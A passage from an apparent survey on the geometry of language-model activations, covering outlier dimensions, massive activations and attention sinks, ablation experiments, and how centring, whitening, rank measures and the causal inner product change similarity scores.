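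Some individual coordinates still have extreme values. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025), Macocco, Graichen and colleagues looked for coordinates in the last layer whose typical value is among the most extreme 1% of all activations. Eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters had between 4 and 38 such coordinates out of several thousand, with 12 in Llama-3-8B and 38 in Qwen-14B. Pythia-12B had 36, though it is the largest model in the family that Machina and Mercer describe as isotropic. Most of these coordinates were not extreme in earlier layers, so a list of dimensions to remove from one layer may be wrong for another.

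How a model was trained only partly predicts whether one coordinate dominates. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) measured the share of variance held by the most variable coordinate in sentence vectors from nineteen models. The larger this share, the more other measures tended to improve on cosine. The share was above 1% in nine models, most of them plain language models, and below 1% in ten, most of them trained for comparing texts by cosine. But E5-Mistral was above 1% despite such training, and multilingual BERT was below 1% without it.

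*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) measured what individual Llama layers add to the residual stream and found that each layer's additions were concentrated in about 500 to 800 of 4,096 dimensions. But the additions of neighbouring layers, taken from different tokens, had an average cosine of −0.004, so these layers don't share a common offset. A shared mean is therefore much less of a concern when comparing layer additions in this model than when comparing the residual stream itself.

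High anisotropy can also distort comparisons between models. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compared twelve small models using RSA with cosine distances. The base version of Gemma-3 1B correlated only weakly with the other eleven (0.17 to 0.25), including its own instruction-tuned version (0.19). The paper attributes this to extreme anisotropy, which makes the cosines so similar that rounding errors and other noise outweigh the real differences between them. This is plausible, especially in low-precision arithmetic. Numbers just below 1 are about 0.004 apart in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, so it would barely separate the cosines of 0.998 and 0.992 in the earlier example. But a dimension with large variance could also lower the correlations. Centring the activations at full precision would help distinguish the two explanations.

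### Geometry without the later weights

These measurements don't take the later weights into account, so they can't show which differences the network uses. The size of a coordinate is not a reliable guide either. When Macocco and colleagues set the outlier dimensions to zero, Qwen-14B's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 49.9% to 32.2%, but OPT-13B's fell only from 42.7% to 42.5%. Yet OPT-13B's four outlier dimensions were far more extreme, at 29 standard deviations above the average size of an activation, compared with 9 in Qwen-14B.

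Directions with low variance can still carry information. Holmström and colleagues trained linear classifiers to recognise which of ten languages a token came from. In the middle layers of Qwen3, SmolLM3 and the larger BLOOM models, classifiers restricted to the components with 98% of the variance did no better than chance, while those given only the remaining 2% were right 96% to 99% of the time. A similarity measure that weights directions by variance would therefore miss the language almost entirely. These results show that the information is available, but not that later layers use it.

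Anisotropy is also not a sign of a worse model. Qwen3 and SmolLM3 were the most anisotropic families in that study by both measures, and they were also the best at applying what they had learned from English examples to other languages. They had far more training data than the older models, so this does not show that anisotropy helps. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) varied the training settings directly. Larger batches consistently raised effective rank without reliably improving performance, and weaker weight decay lowered effective rank with no consistent effect on performance. A training setting can therefore change how widely a model's activations spread without a corresponding change in how well the model works.

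## Interventions: what the largest activations do and how normalisation changes them

A dimension can dominate a similarity score whether it is essential to the network or has almost no effect on what the network does. To find out which, researchers overwrite the largest values while a model runs, or disable the weights that produce them, and record how the predictions change. The results seem to conflict. Disabling two dimensions ruins one model and barely affects another, and a model that fails when a value is set to zero may work normally when that value is replaced with its average.

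### Large at most tokens, or at very few

Some of the confusion comes from conflating rogue dimensions, which take unusual values at many tokens, with massive activations, each of which is a single extreme value in one dimension at one token. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) counts an activation as massive if its size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median in its layer. In Llama 2 7B, a short text produces about 40,000 activations per layer, of which at most four are massive. They lie in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest was 2,622, compared with a median of 0.2.

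Sun, Chen and colleagues also looked for dimensions whose values exceed 6 at more than 6% of tokens, in at least a quarter of the layers and in nearly every text. They found 10 in Llama 2 7B and 25 in the 13B version. None of these dimensions contained massive activations.

Rogue dimensions affect the cosine similarity of almost every pair of tokens, whereas massive activations affect only pairs that include one of the few tokens where they occur. Massive activations can also dominate linear CKA because they contribute so much of the variance. In Llama 2 13B, they occur only at the first token, so excluding that token from the analysis removes them but leaves the rogue dimensions.

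In other models the separation is less clean. Dimension 334 of Gemma 2 2B has a massive activation and is also large at ordinary tokens. *Embracing Anisotropy* (Roh, Cho and Kim, 2026) examined this dimension on a biology question. Averaged over layers, its value was 2,048 at the marker that opens the text, 324 at the next word, and between 130 and 147 at eight other words.

### Disabling dimensions in older models

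In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) disabled dimensions by setting their LayerNorm gain and bias to zero. Each BERT layer ends with a LayerNorm, so this removes the dimension from the layer's output. They chose dimensions whose gain and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. BERT-base has two such dimensions, 308 and 381.

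Disabling both outlier dimensions in all 12 layers of BERT changes only 48 weights, but it raised the model's loss at predicting hidden words from 2.30 to 4.53. Disabling random pairs of dimensions raised it to 2.31. In RoBERTa, disabling two outlier dimensions raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85. The size of the weights did not fully explain the damage, most of which came from removing the same coordinate in layer after layer. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the 24 largest gains in BERT, regardless of layer or dimension, along with the matching biases, the loss rose only to 2.74. Selecting the 24 largest biases instead raised it to 3.42.

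Disabling the two dimensions only in the last layer hardly affected BERT, but the effect grew as the intervention extended to earlier layers. This largely resolves the conflict with Timkey and van Schijndel, who found small effects when they zeroed dimensions in single late layers.

The effect also depended on when Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the two dimensions. Disabling them after fine-tuning BERT on a task lowered scores by 8.6 to 44.1 points, with the largest drop on judging how similar two sentences are. Disabling them before fine-tuning lowered scores by at most 2.9 points. The trained weights therefore depend on these dimensions, but BERT can learn the tasks without them.

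In GPT-2, disabling one dimension raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, although disabling six at once multiplied perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by more than 300. Kovaleva and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 is more robust because it is larger. The intervention was also weaker, because the attention part of each block could still write to the disabled dimension. GPT-2 normalises at the start of each block, so they zeroed only the feed-forward weights that write to the dimension.

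Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, asked what information outlier dimensions hold. They fine-tuned eight models on five yes-or-no language tasks, took the dimension with the highest variance in each, and classified sentences by whether that dimension's value was above or below a threshold. In GPT-2, this rule averaged 79.7% accuracy, compared with 81.9% for the full model. The gap was larger in BERT (69.4% compared with 83.6%) and RoBERTa (71.2% compared with 88.2%).

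At least after fine-tuning, GPT-2 activations that differ in the dominant dimension often belong to different classes, so cosine similarity measures something relevant when it reflects that difference. But fine-tuning may have put the class information there, and the success of a threshold on that dimension does not prove that the model's own classifier relies on it. Other dimensions can carry the same information. In BERT, the fifth-largest outlier dimension did almost as well as the full model on one task where the largest did badly.

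Rudman and colleagues also report that dimensions with more variance classify better. Their method may exaggerate this, because it tries thresholds in steps of 0.5 for every dimension. A typical BERT dimension has a standard deviation below 1, so only a few of those thresholds are useful, while many are useful for GPT-2's highest-variance dimension, which has a standard deviation of about 59.

### Removing a constant or removing a difference

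Setting an activation to zero removes its average value as well as its variation. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) gives the example of an attention head that adds 100 to the residual stream whatever the input. Zeroing the head's output can ruin the model's performance even though the head conveys nothing about the input. Replacing the output with its average removes only the variation. When the paper applied this replacement to the first layer of a small transformer, the squared error rose only from 0.0001 to 0.0002.

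Sun, Chen and colleagues tested massive activations both by zeroing them and by setting them to their averages. Zeroing the four in Llama 2 7B, only in the layer where they first appear, made perplexity infinite and cut average accuracy on five tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing four activations of median size had no effect. Setting the massive activations to their averages left accuracy at 68.94%. Their values vary little across texts. The largest has a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141. The massive activations act as constant biases that the later weights depend on.

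*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tests on many more models. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Original | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
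| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Replacing the largest activations with their average was almost always harmless. The effect of setting them to zero ranged from nothing to total collapse, even within one model family: it was catastrophic in Gemma-7B and negligible in Gemma-3-12B. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would collapse. Models whose largest activations appear and disappear abruptly tended to be degraded more, with exceptions.

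Replacing the largest activations with averages is more informative about similarity than setting them to zero. Owen and colleagues computed separate averages for first tokens and later ones, so their replacement kept the gap between spiking and ordinary tokens and removed only the differences among spikes. Those differences had almost no effect on predictions, so a Euclidean distance that includes them reflects variation the network hardly uses. The zeroing results for Llama and Mistral show that the gap itself can be essential.

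### How a spike forms and attracts attention

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how the largest activations, or spikes, form in Llama and Qwen models. The process starts with the first token, which can attend only to itself. Attention therefore applies a fixed linear map to it, and in these models the map turns it toward one particular direction. In seven models, more than 98% of vocabulary items produced a spike when placed first, and they rarely did so elsewhere. Full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, which has a similar effect.

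A feed-forward block then amplifies that direction. In these models it computes

$$F(\tilde h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\tilde h)\odot W_{\text{up}}\tilde h\big),$$

where $\tilde h$ is the normalised activation, $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. If SiLU changes little, the block multiplies two linear functions of the same input, so its output is quadratic. For the few dimensions that spike, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that one term dominates:

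$$F(\tilde h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot\tilde h)^2,$$

with a large $\lambda_k$ and nearly the same unit vector $s$ for every such dimension. Before any gains, RMSNorm gives $\tilde h$ a length of $\sqrt d$, so $(s\cdot\tilde h)^2$ equals $d$ times the squared cosine between $s$ and $\tilde h$. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, it averages 1 for a random direction and reaches 4,096 for a perfectly aligned one. Because the dimensions share $s$, they spike together and in nearly fixed proportions.

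The residual stream carries the spike forward. Later blocks add to the affected dimensions, but their contributions are usually 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the spike stays almost constant. One or a few blocks near the end then cancel it by adding values of the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the spike appears in the second of 32 layers and disappears in the thirty-first.

In between, every attention and feed-forward block receives a normalised version of the token's vector. The spike dominates the root mean square, so dividing by that value shrinks all the other coordinates to almost nothing and leaves a sparse vector with a few sizeable entries. These entries have nearly fixed proportions, so the normalised vector is almost the same for every spiking token. In Llama 2 7B, the cosines between such tokens varied before the spike formed and approached 1 afterwards.

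Attention computes keys from this vector, so the spiking tokens have nearly the same key in every text. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens match that key better than any other. These heads put most of their attention on the spiking token regardless of its meaning, which makes it an attention sink. Attention weights must add up to 1, and putting most of that weight on a sink lets a head take little information from the other tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that attention in Llama 2 7B adds nearly the same vector from these tokens at every position.

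A cosine of almost 1 between two first tokens therefore reflects what the next block receives, which is two nearly identical vectors. The model still retains the difference between the words in the small coordinates of the residual stream, and normalisation stops suppressing these once a late block cancels the spike.

### One cosine, three places to measure it

Suppose a four-dimensional layer produces two ordinary activations, $a=(12,3,4,0)$ and $b=(12,-3,-4,0)$, and two with a spike, $s=(1200,3,4,0)$ and $t=(1200,-3,-4,0)$. RMSNorm divides $a$ and $b$ by 6.5, and $s$ and $t$ by about 600. Let its learned gains be $(0.25,1,1,1)$.

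| Where measured | Cosine of $a$ and $b$ | Distance of $a$ and $b$ | Cosine of $s$ and $t$ | Distance of $s$ and $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RMSNorm | 0.70 | 10 | 0.99997 | 10 |
| After the division | 0.70 | 1.54 | 0.99997 | 0.017 |
| After the gains | −0.47 | 1.54 | 0.9994 | 0.017 |

Dividing by the root mean square changes the distances but leaves every cosine the same. Both pairs are 10 apart in the residual stream, but when they reach the next block, one pair is 1.54 apart and the other 0.017 apart. The gains then change the cosine of $a$ and $b$ from clearly positive to negative. If the first gain were 2 instead of 0.25, that cosine would rise to 0.92.

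The gains hardly affect $s$ and $t$, because a single coordinate makes up almost the whole vector even if a gain shrinks it. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same explanation for why spiking tokens keep their shared direction when they enter attention.

The right place to measure similarity depends on the purpose. The next block's weights multiply the values after the gains, but, as the mathematical results showed, the cosine similarity of these values can change while the network's function stays the same. Measuring before the gains avoids that ambiguity but counts differences that the gains may then shrink.

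The example also shows why zeroing a spike can do so much damage. If the first coordinate of $s$ becomes 0, RMSNorm divides by 2.5 instead of 600, so the second coordinate reaches the next block as 1.2 instead of 0.005. Zeroing therefore removes the constant and also makes every other coordinate 240 times larger.

### Tracing the spike to one layer or one channel

Shi and colleagues trace the spike to a single layer, which they call the Massive Emergence Layer (layer 7 in Qwen3-4B). In that layer, the normalisation before the feed-forward block amplifies the first token far more than the others, because that token's values are concentrated in dimensions with large gains. The feed-forward block then produces most of the amplification. The spike does not always come from a single layer, since Sun, Canziani and colleagues found two blocks that add spikes in Qwen2.5 7B.

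Shi and colleagues also tested whether all of the constant direction is useful by masking some of the high-gain dimensions in the input to attention from that layer onward. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, masking at a rate of 0.1 raised scores on five benchmarks by 0.09 to 0.85 points without further training. These small gains suggest that a model can work without part of a direction that dominates its similarity scores. The masking weakened the attention sinks but did not eliminate them.

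In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) narrow the cause further, to one coordinate of the feed-forward block's input. In Llama-3.2-1B, this is channel 894. In one random five-token text, its value at the first token was 8.8, while all the other channels were below 2 in absolute value. They also fed the block random vectors with a few large values. Moving the largest value into channel 894 produced a spike, but moving it into channel 0 or 1742 did not. They found a corresponding channel in five other models, with up to 32 billion parameters.

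In their most direct test, they overwrote channel 894 at the first token and measured the share of attention that token received in the next layer. The share was 0.89 in the unmodified model and fell to 0.46 when the channel was set to −7.5 or lower. Some of that 0.46 is unavoidable, because early tokens have few others to attend to. In a ten-token text, even uniform attention would give the first token 0.29.

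However, the share stayed near 0.89 for every value above −2.5, including zero and the values that ordinary tokens have in this channel (−0.8 to 1.0 in the five-token text). A large value is enough to create a spike from random input, and a strongly negative value disrupts the sink, but an ordinary value does not disrupt it. Something else about the first token must also sustain its sink.

Mao and colleagues also dispute the earlier explanation's assumption that SiLU leaves its input nearly unchanged. This was true in only one of their six models, Llama 2 7B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the cosine between SiLU's input and output was 0.23. They prove that the amplification is still quadratic without this assumption. Once the channel's value is large, SiLU passes some units and suppresses the rest, so the output grows with the square of that value. The two accounts of the trigger are compatible if the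 direction $s$ lies close to a single coordinate axis.

### Training models without spikes

Interventions on a trained model show what its weights depend on, but not whether a model trained differently would depend on the same thing. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the design or training at a time. The sink ratio measures how widespread attention sinks are.

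| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Tanh-based function instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Learned gate on each attention channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |

Attention sinks can exist without massive activations, and a model can predict text equally well with few of either. Sun, Chen and colleagues had already removed massive activations from a small GPT-2 by giving each attention head a learned constant key and value, without hurting performance. The size of massive activations also indicates little about their importance. Turning off weight decay tripled their size while perplexity got slightly worse, so a raw similarity score that depends on them can differ greatly between models of about the same quality.

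The gate that removed both attention sinks and massive activations depends on the current activation; a fixed gate left the sink ratio above 41%. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks are a learned substitute for an activation-dependent gate, letting a head contribute less when its output would not be useful. According to *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, sinks reduce the mixing of information among ordinary tokens, and massive activations reduce mixing between the sink and the other tokens.

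Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tested a different explanation, that spikes arise because the residual stream must serve as both working memory and final answer. The test architecture splits these roles between two streams. Layers can write to and erase from a scratch stream, but they can only add to a protected stream, which the model uses to make its predictions. If the double role caused the spikes, the protected stream should have none.

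In a model with 290 million parameters, the largest dimension of the protected stream was 7 times the median, compared with 28 times in a standard model. Its values were 3.4 times as large at the first token as on average, while in the standard model the ratio was 1.0. A stronger penalty on writing to the protected stream raised the protected stream's ratio to 4.7. Vemula takes this as evidence that the model depends on the feature and rebuilds it wherever it makes its predictions.

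A simpler possibility is that the protected stream inherited the outlier from the scratch stream. It accumulates copies of the scratch stream, passed through a map that starts training as the identity, and the outlier sits in dimension 22 in both. The standard model's outlier was no larger at the first token than elsewhere, which makes it a rogue dimension rather than a massive activation. A standard model with normalised queries and keys reached about the same perplexity with a ratio of only 0.13, so the concentration on the first token does not seem necessary at this scale. Vemula trained one model per configuration and notes that spikes are most extreme in much larger models.

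### Large dimensions that respond to topics

Roh and colleagues argue that high-magnitude dimensions develop because they specialise in particular subjects, whereas the findings on spikes could suggest that these dimensions contain only constants, which an analyst can delete before comparing activations. The researchers ranked the dimensions of Gemma 2 2B by average size on exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, and looked at which tokens gave the highest values.

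- Dimension 334 responded to the subject at hand. Biology terms made up 84% of its top 100 tokens on biology questions, and mathematical terms made up 53% on mathematics questions.
- Dimension 1046 responded to numbers, variables and operators in mathematics, but to no particular kind of token in biology.
- Dimension 2106 responded to terms such as "ATP" and "phosphorylation". On mathematics questions, most of its top tokens were general words.

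The change between subjects is good evidence that dimensions 1046 and 2106 are selective. The figures for dimension 334 are harder to judge, since biology questions contain many biology terms anyway.

Roh and colleagues also set single dimensions to zero in every layer. Zeroing the most damaging one for each subject cut average accuracy from 56.5% to 42.0% in Gemma 2 2B and from 73.3% to 22.0% in Qwen3-8B. The 100 largest dimensions for a subject included 89% of the ten most damaging ones, whereas a random 100 would have included less than 5%.

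These drops in accuracy don't show that the models lost knowledge of a subject. Choosing the most damaging of several thousand dimensions based on 50 questions exaggerates the damage somewhat, and zeroing has the ambiguity described above. Dimension 334 ranked first by size in both biology and mathematics, and zeroing it removes both its value of 2,048 at the start of the text and its response to biology terms. If the model depends on that constant value as Llama does, accuracy would fall in every subject.

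In a domain adaptation experiment that did not zero any activations, Roh and colleagues steered the model toward a subject by adding a vector to its activations. The vector was the difference between average activations on desired and undesired examples. Adding only its components in the largest dimensions gave higher accuracy than adding the whole vector in 34 of 57 subjects. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable would occur about one time in eleven, so this is weak evidence that the large dimensions alone are better for steering. It does suggest that they account for much of the full vector's effect.

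Deleting dimension 334 before computing cosines would therefore remove both a near-constant spike at the start of the text and a response to the topic at ordinary words. Replacing the dimension's value with its average, first only at the start marker and then only at ordinary words, would show how much the model depends on each.

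## Tests of corrected measures: centring, rescaling, ranks and whitening

To keep a few dimensions from dominating cosine similarity, analysts usually transform all activations before computing it, or switch to a measure that limits the influence of large values, rather than delete those dimensions one by one. Every such correction assumes that certain differences between activations don't matter, and that assumption can be wrong for a given network.

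### What each correction changes

In the table, $\mu$ is the mean activation over a dataset, $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of dimension $i$, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the dimensions, and $u_1,\dots,u_k$ are the directions with the most variance.

| Correction | What replaces $x$ | Distortion it removes | What it may lose or amplify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | $x-\mu$ | An offset shared by all activations | Loses whatever all the inputs have in common |
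| Standardisation | $(x_i-\mu_i)/\sigma_i$ | The offset and any coordinate with large variance | Amplifies coordinates that hardly vary |
| Removing top components | $(x-\mu)-\sum_{j=1}^k \big(u_j\cdot(x-\mu)\big)u_j$ | The offset and the $k$ dominant directions | Loses any information in those directions |
| Ranks | The rank of each $x_i$ within $x$ | Extreme values in single coordinates | Loses the size of gaps and amplifies tiny ones |
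| Whitening | $\Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu)$ | The offset and all differences in variance | Amplifies the directions with the least variance |

Adding the same vector to every activation shifts the mean by that vector, so subtracting the mean cancels the shift. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that cosine after centring can therefore ignore translations that would change the raw cosine. The information that centring removes depends on the dataset. If every text is in French, centring removes whatever French texts have in common. This is harmless when comparing French sentences with each other, but it hides something the network may use to continue in French.

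Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, proposed removing the mean and the top few components from word vectors. According to *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018), they proposed this because the top components appear to encode word frequency, which arguably has little to do with meaning.

*Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) defines whitening as a transformation that makes the components uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. Standardisation equalises only the variances of the individual coordinates, so it can't fully correct a dominant direction that is spread over many of them. For example, two standardised coordinates with a correlation of 0.99 have a variance of 1.99 in the direction of their sum and 0.01 in the direction of their difference. Whitening makes these variances equal by stretching the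 difference 14 times as much as the sum, so if the difference is mostly noise, that noise counts as much as the signal.

Whitening also makes cosines unaffected by invertible linear maps, which can change ordinary cosines, because such a map changes $\Sigma$ along with the activations. The whitened cosines still depend on the dataset, and if it is small, its size alone can determine them. If 100 sentences have linearly independent activations in 768 dimensions, whitening the directions in which they vary gives every pair a cosine of exactly $-1/99$, whatever the network has learned.

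Combining corrections can undo their benefits. SVCCA keeps only the components with the most variance and then applies CCA. Yao and colleagues note that an invertible map can change which components have the most variance, so SVCCA lacks CCA's invariance to such maps.

The corrections can give completely different results for the same two activations. Suppose three uncorrelated coordinates have means of 10, 0 and 0 and standard deviations of 5, 1 and 0.01. The activations are $x=(15,1,0.01)$ and $y=(5,1,-0.01)$.

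| Measure | Score for $x$ and $y$ |
|---|---|
| Raw cosine | 0.99 |
| Cosine after centring | −0.92 |
| Cosine after removing the top component | 1.00 |
| Cosine after standardisation or whitening | −0.33 |
| Spearman correlation | 1.00 |

If later layers use only the second coordinate, $x$ and $y$ have the same effect on them, and a score of 1 is right. If they use only the first, the two activations lie on opposite sides of the mean, and the centred cosine is the best description. The measure that produces the score of −0.33 gives the third coordinate as much weight as the others, even if that coordinate contains only noise.

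### Nineteen measures on nineteen encoders

Parupudi compared nineteen measures on sentence vectors from nineteen encoders, models that turn a text into a single vector. The comparison used seven datasets of labelled sentence pairs. Three have graded similarity ratings, two mark paraphrases, and two mark whether one sentence implies the other. For each combination of measure, encoder and dataset, Parupudi calculated the rank correlation between the measure's scores and the labels.

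In nine of the encoders, a single coordinate accounts for more than 1% of the total variance. Cosine averaged 0.324 on these, and using the best alternative for each encoder and dataset raised the average by 0.055. On the other ten, cosine averaged 0.602 and the best alternative added 0.001. Choosing the best alternative after seeing the results exaggerates its advantage, but Spearman correlation alone added 0.053 on the first nine.

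| Measure | What a difference in one coordinate contributes | Gain over cosine, concentrated variance | Gain over cosine, even variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev distance | Only the largest difference counts | −0.115 | −0.042 |
| Euclidean distance | Its square | −0.006 | 0.000 |
| Manhattan distance | Its absolute size | +0.028 | −0.001 |
| Fractional distance | Its square root | +0.034 | −0.001 |
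| Canberra distance | Its size relative to the two values | +0.051 | −0.004 |
| Spearman correlation | Only the difference in rank | +0.053 | 0.000 |

On the nine encoders, measures did better the less a single large coordinate dominated them. Pearson correlation, which leaves rogue dimensions almost unchanged, did no better than cosine.

The top coordinate's share of the variance predicted the best alternative's gain with a linear correlation of 0.95. The correlation was still 0.91 without GPT-2, an extreme case with 41% of its variance in one coordinate and a gain of 0.148. The average cosine between random pairs was a weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.69. In E5-large, random pairs have an average cosine of 0.70, but the top coordinate has only 0.2% of the variance, and switching measures gained almost nothing. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average cosine is lower, at 0.57, but the top coordinate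 has 15% of the variance, and the best alternative gained 0.067. As in the earlier example, a coordinate that varies disturbs the ranking of pairs far more than a constant offset does.

Parupudi also tested other explanations. Model size does not account for the difference, since SFR-Embedding-Mistral has about as many parameters as Qwen2.5-7B but gained only 0.004. Vector length does not either, because scaling all vectors to length 1 left the average gain unchanged. A third possibility, that the alternatives help wherever cosine does badly, is harder to rule out. The correlation with variance stayed at 0.93 after controlling for cosine's own score, but only one encoder had both a low cosine score and evenly spread variance.

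Parupudi tested the cause more directly by removing the ten components with the most variance. On the nine encoders with concentrated variance, cosine's score rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the best alternative's advantage over cosine shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10%. On the other ten encoders, removing the top components lowered cosine's score by 0.014, so those components contained useful information.

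Removing components therefore helped more than switching measures, which would have raised the average to only about 0.38. Timkey and van Schijndel had likewise found that standardisation often improved agreement with human ratings more than Spearman correlation did. Parupudi's nineteen measures did not include cosine after centring or standardisation, so it is unknown how much those simpler corrections would improve the average. Neither removing components nor switching measures brought the average close to the 0.602 for the other ten encoders, most of which had been trained to compare texts.

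### Adding a constant to every activation

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested measures on the task of deciding which concept a unit responds to. Each measure compares a vector of the unit's activations on many inputs with a vector recording whether the concept is present in each input. A good measure gives correct pairs of units and concepts higher scores than incorrect ones. The researchers evaluated each measure by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for perfect separation and close to 0 for random guessing.

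One check used a network trained on bird photographs in which each unit of one layer corresponds to a known concept. Adding 1 to every activation of these units reduced cosine's result from 0.8985 to 0.0443 but left the results of all the other measures unchanged, including Pearson correlation's 0.8883. The paper's text gives different figures for cosine, 99.07% and 0.93%, which also show a large drop.

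To see why this happens, suppose a unit outputs 1 on 10 of 1,000 inputs and 0 on the rest. The correct concept is present in exactly those 10 inputs. An unrelated concept is present in 500 inputs, including 5 of the 10.

| Measure | Correct concept | Unrelated concept |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Cosine after adding 1 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Pearson correlation, before and after | 1.00 | 0.00 |

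After the shift, the unit's vector is mostly ones, so it resembles the labels of any concept present in many inputs. Centring subtracts the unit's mean over the inputs, which removes the added constant exactly. The next layer can cancel the constant by changing its biases, so the constant has no functional importance and the low scores come entirely from the measure.

Here, Pearson correlation is the same as cosine similarity after centring, because each vector lists one unit's activations on many inputs. The two measures are not equivalent in Parupudi's comparison, where each vector lists many units' activations on one input.

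Cosine passed the paper's two main sanity checks, which test whether a score drops when a concept's labels become too few or too many. But it failed after a constant shift, which illustrates Oikarinen and colleagues' warning that passing those checks does not guarantee a good measure.

Spearman correlation, the best alternative in Parupudi's comparison, was the worst measure here. It averaged 0.09 in the tests on units with known concepts, compared with 0.88 for Pearson and 0.87 for cosine. Ranking reduces the influence of the few largest values, which helps when those values are a nuisance. But many units respond strongly to only a few inputs, so their largest values are the signal, and ranking also turns tiny differences among all the other inputs into large ones. If the 990 zeros in the example were tiny random numbers, the correct concept would have a Spearman correlation of only 0.17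 with the unit.

### An inner product from the unembedding matrix

The causal inner product corrects the ordinary dot product using a requirement about meaning. Training fixes a model's unembeddings only up to an invertible map and a shift, so Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, see no obvious reason why ordinary dot products between unembeddings should be meaningful. They look for a principle that selects a better inner product.

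They represent a concept such as male→female by a direction, estimated as the average difference between the unembeddings of word pairs like "king" and "queen". Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Male→female and English→French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English→French and English→Russian are not, because one word can't be both French and Russian. Their principle is that the directions of separable concepts should be perpendicular.

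Enforcing this directly would require good estimates for a huge number of concepts. Park and colleagues instead assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept reveals little about a separable one. Knowing that a word is French, for example, doesn't tell you whether it refers to a man or a woman. If $\Sigma_g$ is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings over the vocabulary, this leads to

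$$\langle a,b\rangle_C = a^\top \Sigma_g^{-1}\, b.$$

The derivation leaves one free number per dimension, or 4,096 in Llama 2 7B. Park and colleagues set them all to 1 and acknowledge that they have no principle for this choice. The formula then gives the ordinary dot product of the whitened vectors, as *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) also explains.

Under the causal inner product, most pairs of the 27 concepts tested in Llama 2 7B were nearly perpendicular. The exceptions were mostly between related concepts, such as two changes of verb form. To the researchers' surprise, ordinary dot products also made most separable concepts nearly perpendicular, although the direction for word frequency overlapped with many of them. In Gemma 2B, ordinary dot products did not reflect meaning, but the causal inner product still did.

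Park and colleagues also used the formula to steer the model, adding a multiple of $\Sigma_g^{-1}w$ to its final activation, where $w$ is a concept's direction. After the words "Long live the", adding enough of the male→female vector made "queen" the most likely next word instead of "king". Adding the vector did not change the relative probabilities of "king" and "King".

The steering results show that the directions can control the output, but they are not independent evidence for this inner product. Adding $\Sigma_g^{-1}w$ changes the difference between the scores of "queen" and "king" by

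$$(g_{\text{queen}}-g_{\text{king}})^\top\Sigma_g^{-1}w,$$

which is the causal inner product of the word pair and the concept. The same identity holds for any other inner product $a^\top Mb$ if the steering vector is $Mw$. Park and colleagues' check that separable concepts are uncorrelated over the vocabulary reduces to the same quantity, because the covariance of $a^\top\Sigma_g^{-1}g$ and $b^\top\Sigma_g^{-1}g$ is $a^\top\Sigma_g^{-1}b$.

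### The same geometry for random concepts

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to categories such as "animal", which have no natural opposite. In their account, the vectors for a set of categories form the corners of a polytope, the many-dimensional counterpart of a polygon. When one category contains another, as "animal" contains "mammal", the difference between their vectors is perpendicular to the vector for the broader category. They tested this on more than 900 concepts in Gemma and Llama 3.

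Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues disputed the evidence from both papers in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, which they posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2024 and published as an ICLR conference blog post in 2025. They ran Park and colleagues' code on three new cases:

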